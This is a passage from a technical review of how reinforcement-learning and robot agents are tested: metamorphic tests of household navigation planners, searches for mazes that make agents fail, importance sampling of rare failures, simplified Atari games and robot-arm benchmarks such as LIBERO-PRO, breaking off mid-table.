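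| Planner | Success rate | Efficiency on completed tasks | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 47.5% | 0.69 | 26.5% |
| SigLIP | 55.0% | 0.77 | 31.2% |
| SigLIP-Nav | 57.5% | Not reported | 33.0% |
| SigLIP-Det | 85.0% | 0.72 | 37.0% |

The more often a planner succeeds, the more violations it has. Wu and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 has the fewest because it generalizes better, but it is also the least efficient of the three planners with known efficiency. More likely, DINOv2 fails in many of the harder houses, so they don't count toward its violation rate, while SigLIP-Det finishes there by a long route. Comparing the planners only in houses that all four can solve would test this.

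The researchers also measure the severity of each violation:

severity = (steps in source case − steps in follow-up case) / steps in source case

For the toilet it is (367 − 113) / 367, or 69%. A violation is slight up to 10%, moderate up to 20% and severe above that. Severe violations were generally the most common. For SigLIP-Det with a forced detour and a nearby target, 45.9% of pairs were severe violations, 11.5% moderate and 9.8% slight. The researchers conclude that their method is particularly good at finding severe violations, but the severe category is also by far the widest. The measure can understate the waste, because the follow-up route may itself be longer than necessary.

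### Comparison with other tests

Wu and colleagues compared their method with six others. The best of these, an existing form of metamorphic testing that transforms the environment (for example, geometrically), found violations in 27.3% of cases, 4.6 percentage points below their method. Adding obstacles found violations in 20.3%. Restarting the agent partway along its route, to see whether it then took longer than before, found them in 12.2%. Checking for places the agent visited more than twice found them in 5.1%, and two ways of randomly altering the network's weights found them in 2.2% and 3.2%. The paper's introduction gives the baselines' rate as 5.7%, which is the average of only the four weakest.

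A test with a higher violation rate is better only if the additional violations are real. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked this for a self-driving system by adding vehicles and traffic cones in places that should not affect the best path, then looking for large changes in the car's path. The automatic check flagged 63.9 paths as non-optimal on average, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues unanimously confirmed 38.7 of them, or 61%. Unanimity is a strict standard, but the car received perfect information about its surroundings, so its decisions should have been easier to judge than a search through a house.

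The simulator can provide a better check for the household planners. The program they imitated can calculate the shortest path to the target, and Wu and colleagues already use the lengths of reference paths to sort tasks into short, medium and long. Comparing every completed route with its reference path would show how much waste the four relations don't capture. That comparison would still measure the planner against a program that knows where the target is.

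### Finding the target by luck

*Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (2024) uses metamorphic relations to find non-optimal plans from AI planners. These planners usually work from a complete description of the problem, so the existence of a shorter plan shows that the planner missed one it could have computed. A household agent, by contrast, has to find out where things are as it goes.

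Suppose a toilet is equally likely to be in the left or the right room, each 20 steps from the hall. An agent that tries the left room first needs 20 steps if the toilet is there and 60 if it has to come back and try the right room. Its average is 40 steps, and no other rule does better. Suppose a forced detour then sends it towards a lamp in the right room. In every house with the toilet on the right, the detour shortens the route from 60 steps to 20, a severe violation of 67%. The test would find violations in half the houses, although the agent's choice was as good as any given what it knew.

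Something similar may have happened in the 367-step case. If that case used the standard setting, the agent spent about 92 steps heading for the other object and only about 21 more reaching the toilet, so the detour had apparently taken it most of the way there. Wu and colleagues say that a detour can give the agent more information about the house and allow a more direct route afterwards. The filter also adds some hindsight, because it chooses the detour after the first run and sends the agent far from its first path.

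The other changes can also affect what the agent sees. In one house, an agent needed 149 steps to find a bed in the original light but only 44 in dimmer light. The researchers explain that the dimmer light made the bed stand out, while in the original light the agent entered the bedroom and failed to notice it. A narrower view can help similarly, because the target fills more of the image. These long routes are weaknesses, but they seem to come from poor object recognition rather than poor choices about where to look.

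### Random variation between runs

A second run can also be shorter by chance. Ehsani and colleagues' planners sample each action from the network's probabilities, and at test time the software also randomly blurs, crops and recolours the camera images. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs of the unchanged case, so how many violations would occur without their changes is unclear.

Many unchanged reruns could count as violations. If t is the chance that two runs of the same case have the same length, the second is shorter with probability (1 − t)/2. With two rooms and an agent that picks one at random each time, t is one half, so a quarter of unchanged reruns would count as violations. With no ties, half would. The reported average of 31.9% is between those two rates.

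Some of the results suggest that the planners were more consistent than this. When the researchers randomly altered the weights of SigLIP and SigLIP-Nav, they found no shorter routes. If ordinary reruns often gave shorter routes, slightly altered networks should have done so too, unless the alterations were so damaging that the agents rarely reached the target. DINOv2's success also seems to have been repeatable. At a success rate of 47.5%, it should complete about 95 of 200 source cases, and about 93 pairs remained in which both runs had succeeded. Its routes could still have varied widely in length between runs.

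### Controls that would settle the question

The simplest control is to run the unchanged case many times. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) did this for reinforcement learning agents in simple games, such as driving on a highway. They looked for states in which an agent crashed although it had avoided crashing in a harder version of the same state. A crash under one random seed is only provisional evidence of a fault, because the same decisions may succeed under other seeds. They therefore ran the agent 50 times in each state and compared how often it crashed. In a lunar landing game, these runs confirmed 98% of the faults found with a single seed, so one pair of runs can be good evidence. However, the agents received the full state of the game as input and did not have to search for anything.

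For the household planners, researchers could run the source case and the follow-up case 50 times each and compare the average number of steps, counting a failed run as the maximum allowed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* offers an option that needs less computation.

This 2025 paper makes each test repeatable by fixing the simulator's random seed and always taking the agent's most likely action. This removes chance differences between runs, but it still leaves only a single pair of runs to compare, and in a house, one different action early on can send the agent into another room.

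It would also help to report how often the second route was longer. The cosmetic change shortened 37.0% of routes. If it lengthened about as many, the new lighting and materials probably just varied the route lengths at random, and we could infer little about the original choices from the shorter routes.

Repeated runs can't rule out that the detour was shorter by luck, because the toilet is in the same place every time. If an agent always tries the left room first, the detour would be shorter in all 50 pairs. To test the agent's choice fairly, researchers would have to keep everything it has seen the same, move the toilet among the places where it could plausibly be, and fix the detour in advance. An agent that searches as well as possible could have chosen the detour itself, so the detour can't be shorter on average than the agent's own route. In the two-room example, both routes would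 average 40 steps and the agent would pass. If the detour were still shorter on average, the agent's search would have been poor even given what it knew.

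## Searching for the layouts on which an agent fails

The household tests used ordinary houses with small changes. Researchers can also search possible layouts for the ones an agent handles worst, which an average over randomly generated layouts may not reveal. If an agent always fails in one maze out of 10,000 and never in the others, its success rate is 99.99%, and a test on 1,000 random mazes will miss that maze about nine times in ten.

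An agent may fail on a maze that looks easy to a person. A generator that scatters many walls seldom produces a nearly empty maze, so the agent may have rarely encountered one in training.

### Simple mazes that defeat good agents

An early example is *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues. They studied a task in which an agent has to find a goal in a 3D maze, which it sees from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched the average human score in randomly generated mazes of this kind. The researchers searched over the structure of the mazes and found some in which the agents failed to reach the goal, including surprisingly simple ones.

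Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe the search in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* as derivative-free optimisation that minimises the agent's expected reward. "Derivative-free" means that the program needs only the agent's score in each maze it tries, not a formula for how moving a wall would change that score. A search of this kind typically runs the agent in several mazes, keeps those with the lowest scores, alters them and repeats.

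The search found mazes on which the agents were likely to fail, which random sampling almost never did. The agents still failed often after the researchers removed many of the walls. This narrows down the cause and makes it less likely that the original mazes were just too complicated.

A search also favours mazes in which the agent was merely unlucky. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in every maze, and a program runs it 10 times in each of 1,000 mazes. The agent then has about an 80% chance of failing five or more times in at least one maze. Researchers therefore need to rerun the agent in the mazes they find before reporting how often it fails there.

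Mazes on which one agent failed also tended to make other agents fail, even those with a significantly different network architecture. The failures were therefore not just quirks of one training run. The agents may have failed because their training mazes were similar, or because the mazes they failed on contain something that is hard for any agent of this type. Training new agents on mazes like those that caused the failures would help to distinguish these explanations.

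A search for the mazes with the lowest reward will also pick unsolvable ones unless the researchers exclude them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* avoids this problem by using regret to choose training levels.

### How long random testing takes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked on failures that are rare but catastrophic. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n random episodes is

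(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If an agent fails with a small probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failures is still about 37% after 1/p episodes, and it takes about 3/p episodes to bring it down to 5%. For example, a company that considers one at-fault crash worse than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

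The same problem arises in simulation. In one of their two tasks, the agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, an evaluator would need to run about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A program could learn to predict which configurations are dangerous, but an agent that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Their predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition, such as the humanoid's pose or the shape of a race track. Its other inputs are the stage of training and, where it varied, the amount of random exploration.

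To see why this can work, suppose the failure probability is a product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of configuration x, and h(θ) is the weakness of agent version θ. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The network's estimate of h for the final agent may be wrong, but the error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of configurations doesn't change. Real failures do not factorise this neatly. If the final agent fails in ways that the weaker versions never did, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong configurations.

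The search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats until the agent fails. The table gives medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
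| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that made the agent fail in training. In the humanoid task, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others, so the method found none of its failures.

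### Estimating the failure rate without bias

The share of failures in a guided search greatly overstates how often the agent fails, because the search picks hard configurations on purpose. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*, which runs hard configurations more often but gives each failure in them less weight. Their estimator draws a random configuration x and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure probability. Otherwise it draws again. After T runs of the agent,

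estimated failure rate = Z × (1/T) × Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

where Cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it did not, and Z is the average of √f over a large random sample of configurations. Computing Z is cheap because it doesn't require running the agent.

Suppose 1% of tracks are hard and the agent crashes on a tenth of those, but never on the others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The predictor overestimates the danger and gives a √f of 1 for hard tracks and 0.1 for easy ones, so Z is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. About 9.2% of the tracks kept for testing are hard. In 1,000 runs on these tracks, the agent crashes about 9.2 times, and the estimated failure rate is 0.109 × 9.2/1,000, or about 0.1%. Random testing would produce about one crash in 1,000 runs.

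The predictions were wrong in this example, but the estimate was still right on average. The estimate is right on average for any predictor that gives a probability above zero wherever the agent can fail. Better predictions reduce the variance of the estimate, and taking their square root minimises the variance if they are exact.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading. If the predictor rates a dangerous kind of track as nearly safe, the estimator will seldom sample it. Most estimates will then be too low, and the occasional one that includes a crash on such a track will be far too high. Uesato and colleagues expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to tend to overestimate danger. They also suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

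Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 on the driving task, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 on the humanoid task. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are smaller than those for finding a single failure because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even with 500,000 episodes in total, so it couldn't rank those 36. Using the guided estimates, the researchers chose a version that was less than a third as likely to fall. Later versions were not always more reliable, so choosing the last one would have been a poor strategy.

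### Newer searches

Later tools also learn from training records but have different search objectives. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, looks for configurations with a high predicted failure probability, which can produce many versions of the same failure. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added a second objective, maximizing the difference between a new configuration and those already chosen. They grouped failed runs with similar trajectories and counted each group as one unique failure. Their search found up to 83% more unique failures than INDAGO in a self-driving task and up to 40% more in a parking task.

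*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the predictor with a learned model of the environment and the agent, similar to the model in Dreamer. The model generates imagined episodes for a given configuration and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. *DreamTest* then runs the agent in the real simulator on the 50 configurations with the highest estimated chance of failure. The table shows the average number of new failures found with each predictor, using the best search method for that predictor.

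| Task | DreamTest | Best other predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | At most 4 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | Fewer than 1 |

The advantage over other predictors was statistically significant in parking and driving but not in the humanoid task. Imagining the episode mattered most in driving, where the outcome depends on a long interaction with the road. It made little difference for the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

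Xu and colleagues also found two faults in earlier evaluations. First, the evaluations treated outcomes recorded during training as correct for the finished agent. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 parking configurations, 71 recorded failures passed and 20 recorded passes failed, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Second, the evaluations counted failures that a search merely repeated. In one driving search that started from known failures, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures per run were exact repeats.

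### Rare failures and the rule behind them

Finding a layout on which an agent fails doesn't by itself show how often the agent will fail in use. The maze search looked for extreme cases and didn't estimate their frequency, and DreamTest's 12.2 failures in 50 runs can't be read as a 24% failure rate in use. Importance sampling does give a rate, but only for the distribution of configurations the researchers chose, and that choice can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues' driving agent left the road on 12.8% of the tracks they reran from its training records, but on fewer than 1 in 50 newly generated tracks.

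A rare failure can still help researchers work out which rule an agent follows and predict where else it will fail. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes* gives an example from a 2024 experiment with a maze-solving network, which was not a reinforcement learning agent. The researchers compared the network with dead-end filling, a method that keeps blocking off dead ends until only the route to the goal remains. The method works in mazes without loops, but a loop has no dead end to block.

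The network agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes and failed in the same way as that method when mazes had loops. Its correct solutions were consistent with any method that solves mazes, so its failures were better evidence of which method it had learned. The match was only approximate, because the network also failed when the starting square was not a dead end. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes* reports no clear evidence that the many other networks trained for the study had learned a recognizable method.

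A single failed maze therefore suggests, at most, a rule the agent might be following. To test it, researchers have to predict the outcome in other layouts, including some where an agent following that rule should succeed. If the agent fails only where the rule predicts failure, the rule may matter in use even when the original maze is very unlikely to occur. For example, a maze generator might rarely produce layouts with few internal walls, even though they could be common in city offices.

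### Bad decisions and missing skill

A failed episode shows a bad decision if the agent had a better option, could have known it was better, and was able to carry it out, so the configuration must at least be solvable. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs of a separately trained agent, so staying upright was possible from each. Even so, a fall mainly shows a lack of skill, because balancing involves continual small corrections and no clear choice between options.

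Success in a harder version of the task is some evidence of skill. *Gimitest* found over 100 cases in Cart Pole, a game where a moving cart must balance a pole, in which an agent succeeded from a larger starting angle but failed from a smaller one. However, the agent may have learned the right corrections for only some angles, so even these failures could come from gaps in skill.

One wrong turn in a maze can ruin an entire episode, so *AMaze* (2024), a maze generator for testing agents, also scores them separately on empty corridors, corridors with lures, and intersections with clues or traps. An agent that chooses correctly at 95% of forks and can't recover from a mistake will get through a maze with 20 forks only 36% of the time. A search for this agent's worst mazes would favour those with many forks, although its error rate is the same at every fork. A failure in a maze with only one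 or two forks is better evidence of a faulty rule, provided that the agent can move around normally and see what it needs to.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate task difficulty from repeated errors in language-model agents. It accepts a test only if a reference solution passes it and an agent that does nothing fails it. When an agent fails, another language model proposes a cause and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. For example, if the agent computes a total but never saves the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. An error counts as the agent's behaviour if there are at least three siblings and it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. It counts as specific to the original task if it never recurs.

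The threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because the agent gets several attempts at each sibling and one recurrence is enough. With three attempts per sibling, an agent that makes the error a third of the time would make it at least once in about 70% of siblings. With three siblings, it would meet the two-thirds threshold about 79% of the time. Reporting the share of attempts in which the error recurs would distinguish this agent from one that makes the error every time.

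## Atari games made easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier and checked whether trained agents still played well. By contrast, a search for layouts on which an agent fails may find ones that are too hard for it. A person who can cross a busy road can also cross it when the traffic has stopped, so an agent that can cross only when the traffic is moving has probably learned something other than how to avoid cars.

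### Editing a game's memory

An Atari game keeps its current state, such as the position of each object, in the console's memory. The software HackAtari changes a game by overwriting some of these values as it runs. In Pong, for example, one value shows whether the ball is moving towards the agent. While it is, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the paddle stands still. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the software with 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of them make the game simpler, because overwriting memory works well for switching something off or holding it in place.

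Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, so the tests were zero-shot. Six kinds of agent saw the screen as pixels. They included DQN, which estimates the value of each action, PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the others.

Other agents received information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Some got simplified images that show where the objects are but not their colours, and some got a list of positions and object types. A third kind, SCoBots, chooses actions based on relations such as the distance between the ball and a paddle, using a decision tree that a person can read.

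### Scoring the agents

Points mean different things in different games, so the researchers compared each agent with random play and with an expert human:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (expert − random)

A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the expert. To compare an agent's play before and after a change, they used

performance change = (agent − random, in the variation) / (agent − random, in the original) − 1

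A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. Random play scores about −20.6 and the expert 14.6, a difference of 35.2. PPO scored 18 in the original game, 38.6 above random play, so its human-normalised score was 38.6/35.2, or 1.10. When the opponent's paddle stood still, PPO scored −15, which is 5.6 above random play. This is a performance change of 5.6/38.6 − 1, or −85%.

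By interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the values), the human-normalised score fell by 1.3 for DQN, 1.2 for PPO and 0.5 for IMPALA. IMPALA still averaged above the expert level. SCoBots' score fell by only 0.2, but in some games, such as Kangaroo, they scored 0 in the original version and so had no points to lose.

Subtracting the random score does not fully correct for a change in how easy points are to earn. In the Asterix variation, random play earned about nine times as much as in the original. IMPALA's performance change there was over 7,000%, but an agent that played no better than before might also have shown a large gain.

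The table lists scores for four games, first in the original and then in the variation. The human players were volunteers with less than half an hour of practice.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
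| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |

### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, DQN and PPO agents went from winning easily to losing heavily when the opponent stood still. A player who watches the ball should do at least as well after this change, since the opponent gets a later start on the next shot. The agents likely learned the shortcut of moving to the height of the opponent's paddle. In the original game that paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height.

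Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had discovered this rule by inspecting how a SCoBots agent made its decisions. They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing, and pixel-based agents failed even to catch the ball. SCoBots agents retrained without access to the opponent's position coped with the changed games.

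These results are better evidence than the lower score alone. The decision tree shows what one SCoBots agent used, and the retraining shows that an agent can learn to play from the ball. Neither result explains how a pixel-based network works internally, but removing the opponent's paddle and holding it still both suggest that these networks also rely on it. A missing paddle could confuse a network because the picture looks unusual, whereas a stationary paddle looks normal in any single frame. IMPALA lost only 3 points, so it apparently relied less on the opponent.

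*Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's action, looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. A map can show that a paddle affects the agent's action without showing how.

### Stopped cars and missing monkeys

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and a collision knocks it back. When the cars are stopped, a player only has to walk through the gaps. DQN never got across, and PPO crossed about 8 times instead of 31. The agents may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which would leave them waiting forever.

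A second variation, labelled as stopping the cars at the edge, provides some support for this. PPO scored 39 there, more than in the original game, so stationary cars alone do not make it fail. But IMPALA did better in the first variation, scoring 35 there and 11 in the second, which a habit of waiting for nearby cars does not explain. The position of the stopped cars seems to matter, but researchers would have to move the cars one at a time and watch where the chicken stops to learn which rule each agent follows.

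In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen. She earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching the monkeys that attack her. The easier version removes the monkeys and coconuts, so she can walk safely to the joey. PPO scored 0 in this version, the same as random play, so it neither reached the joey nor collected any fruit. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey.

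That policy scored well in the original game, where PPO got 13,525 points and the expert only 3,035. The reward function gives points for punches, so the policy fit it, even if the designers cared more about the joey. PPO may also have failed in the easier game partly because it lacked the skill, since an agent that scored by punching monkeys may never have learned the route to the top. Trained agents can learn to complete the level, as guided SCoBots did after a person added rewards and selected their inputs.

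### What the human study shows

To check that the changes made the games easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited 128 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and a variation of it for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. It is therefore doubtful that these two variations are easier than the original games.

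The study supports calling most of the other changes easier for people, but its comparison between people and agents is uneven. Everyone played the variation last, when they had more practice, and could learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. The gains in Freeway, Kangaroo and Frostbite are so large that practice alone seems unlikely to explain them. In Pong, people improved from −15 to −12, which is within measurement uncertainty.

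A change in performance is also weak evidence of who plays better. People were already losing badly in the original version of Pong. In the variation, their performance rose by 55% and PPO's fell by 85%, which left the two scores only about 3 points apart.

For the human study, the researchers picked variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to hold steady or improve. The 15 games therefore show that such failures occur in many games, but they can't show what share of all simplifications would cause one.

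### Easy for people, new to the network

A change that makes a game easier for people may still produce images unlike any the network has seen. The agent could then fail because it no longer recognises the ball, even if it would otherwise have made a good choice. The human study can't rule this out, since people recognise a ball in any colour.

Some of the variations change only colours. When the paddle and ball in Breakout were made red, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. When all the blocks were made red instead, it scored slightly higher than in the original game. In Boxing, making the agent's own boxer red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. The colour changes did not affect the best move, so the failures are evidence of poor recognition, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how the agent chooses.

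The object-based agents serve as a control, and their results suggest that unfamiliar appearance is not the whole problem. One of them, which received a separate simplified image for each type of object, scored 371 in the original Breakout and 390 with the red paddle and ball. But object-based agents often failed to cope when a game's rules changed and its objects stayed the same. The score of an agent that received a list of objects and their positions fell from 19 to −20 in Pong, from 31 to 0 in Freeway and from 2,821 to 60 in Frostbite.

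These agents had no colours or textures to misread, so their failures must have another cause. Their input could still be unfamiliar, however. A list in which the opponent stands still while the ball approaches is as unusual as the corresponding series of pictures, and a network may respond badly to any unfamiliar combination of numbers. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later applied the same test to agents of this kind trained on 13 Atari games.

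### Splitting the agent in two

A more direct way to separate the causes is to test parts of the agent. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a network into a recognition part ρ, which turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decision part π, which turns those numbers into an action. If V(ρ, π) is the expected return of the combination and V* is the best possible return, then

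recognition regret = V* − max V(ρ, π′), over all decision parts π′

decision regret = max V(ρ, π′) − V(ρ, π), over all decision parts π′

The first is the loss that remains even with the best decision part for that recognition part. The second is the additional loss from the agent's actual decision part. The two add up to ordinary regret.

To estimate recognition regret and decision regret after a change, the researchers need three scores in the changed game. Score A comes from the original agent. For score B, they keep the agent's recognition part fixed and retrain only its decision part in the changed game. For score C, they train both parts there. Recognition regret is approximately C − B, and decision regret is approximately B − A.

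The experiment used small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and open a locked door. In training, a red door was always in the north, a green one in the centre and a blue one in the south, so an agent could solve the mazes using either the colour or the position of the door. In the test, every door and key was grey. Image filters controlled which of the two cues was available, and rewards were scaled so that regret was at most 1.

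| What the agent could see | Regret in training | Regret in grey mazes | Recognition share | Decision share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Door position but no colours | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colours, with false doors hiding the true position | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The agents in the first and last rows did almost equally badly in the grey mazes, but for different reasons. The agent that could see everything had kept both the door's position and its colour in its internal representation. A grey door in the north was therefore a new input for its decision part, and retraining that part recovered most of the loss. The agent with false doors had learned to recognise little besides colour, so a new decision part had much less information to use. The results varied widely between the five training runs, especially for the first agent,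 so the exact split between the two causes is uncertain.

Pong separated recognition regret from decision regret more clearly. The researchers removed all randomness from the game, ended it after the first point and added a bar that counted the frames. One agent saw only the bar, and learned to win by making the right moves at the right times. When the game began after a short random delay, its regret rose to 0.954, of which 0.737 was recognition regret, because the bar no longer showed where the ball was. Another agent saw the game beside a decorative pattern. With a new pattern, its regret was 0.642, nearly all of it decision regret.

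The best remedy for decision regret isn't always in the decision part. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the second agent's failure to a recognition part that passed on irrelevant details, which then caused the decision part to make errors. The split between recognition regret and decision regret also depends on where one divides the network. If the recognition part passed on the whole image, recognition regret would be zero and the entire loss would count as decision regret. When the researchers made the maze agent's representation smaller, its decision regret fell, but the agent then relied on colour and its recognition regret rose, with no overall gain.

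The same procedure could test the pixel-based agents in HackAtari's Pong. Researchers would retrain only PPO's decision part, with the opponent standing still. If PPO soon won again, its recognition part must have kept enough information about the ball. If PPO kept losing, the agent may have stopped registering the ball's height because the position of the opponent's paddle had always indicated it. Trinh and colleagues' result in CoinRun resembles the second case, since a controller given only the agent's internal representation could not detect when the coin was there.

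Retraining agents for many variations used to take days, but newer software makes it much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Atari games to run on graphics processors, where a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of pixels in under an hour. Having the games' full code also makes it possible to change things that HackAtari cannot, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games again mostly did worse in the modified ones. However, some modifications turn bonuses into penalties, and an agent that keeps collecting a former bonus in a zero-shot test has had no chance to learn that its value has changed.

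## Robot arms with moved objects

Researchers also commonly test robot arms by moving an object. Many arms now run on a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the arm's next movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. The standard test consists of 50 episodes of each of 40 tasks, and the best models succeed in well over 90% of the episodes.

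LIBERO results come from systems that learned in different ways. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 (the last two from the company Physical Intelligence) learned by imitating demonstrations and received no reward. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. General-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can also control an arm without training on the benchmark's tasks.

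### Replayed movements

Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, background and success condition as its training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. Their harder version of the benchmark changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps the objects' places, and the task test requires a different object or action in a familiar scene.

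When only the objects' appearance or the wording changed, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in about 90% of episodes or more. When objects swapped positions or the task changed, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 21% of episodes with swapped objects and in under 1% of those with a new task. OpenVLA still averaged 52% over the five kinds of change. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that a model can raise such an average by repeating its training movements, which is enough to score highly on reworded instructions and restyled objects.

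Zhou and colleagues concluded from the arms' behavior that the models were replaying remembered movements. When the researchers put alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm grasped at the air where the dressing usually stood. The arm still fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Performing the usual task is a reasonable guess when the instruction is meaningless, but grasping at an empty spot is harder to justify because the camera images show that nothing is there. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, cautions that such observations do not by themselves establish that the models memorized movements.

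Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object known distances in ten tasks to measure how much π0.5 depends on the object's usual position. When they moved it along one axis of the table, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of episodes at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. An arm that repeated one fixed movement would probably miss an object moved 14 cm, so π0.5 apparently adjusts its movements to some extent. At 35 cm, half of the episodes were impossible for any policy because the object started beyond the arm's reach.

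### When the instruction didn't change

The near-zero results on new tasks may be partly due to an error in the test. LIBERO-PRO stores the new instruction inside each task file, but the usual test programs take the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. Singh and Kanjilal explain that a model tested this way receives the old instruction but is scored on the new task, so it fails if it follows the instruction it was given.

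They could not determine which published results this problem affects. In an independent rerun of π0.5, posted in an online discussion, supplying the new instruction raised the model's success rate on new tasks from 4% to 26%. The position test doesn't have this problem because its instruction stays the same.

π0.5 failed about three times in four even with the right instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in simulation and on real robots. When the instruction named a different visible object, every model tested mostly picked up the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. The instruction affected predictions inside the networks but had little effect on the final action.

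### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests a wider range of changes, with 10,030 altered tasks of seven kinds. The table compares OpenVLA with two newer models. One is SimpleMemVLA, from the paper *SimpleMemVLA* by Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026). The other is a version of ABot-M0 that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained for *RoboSeed*. All three learned from demonstrations of the standard tasks and had no training on the altered ones.

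| What changed | OpenVLA | SimpleMemVLA | ABot-M0 |
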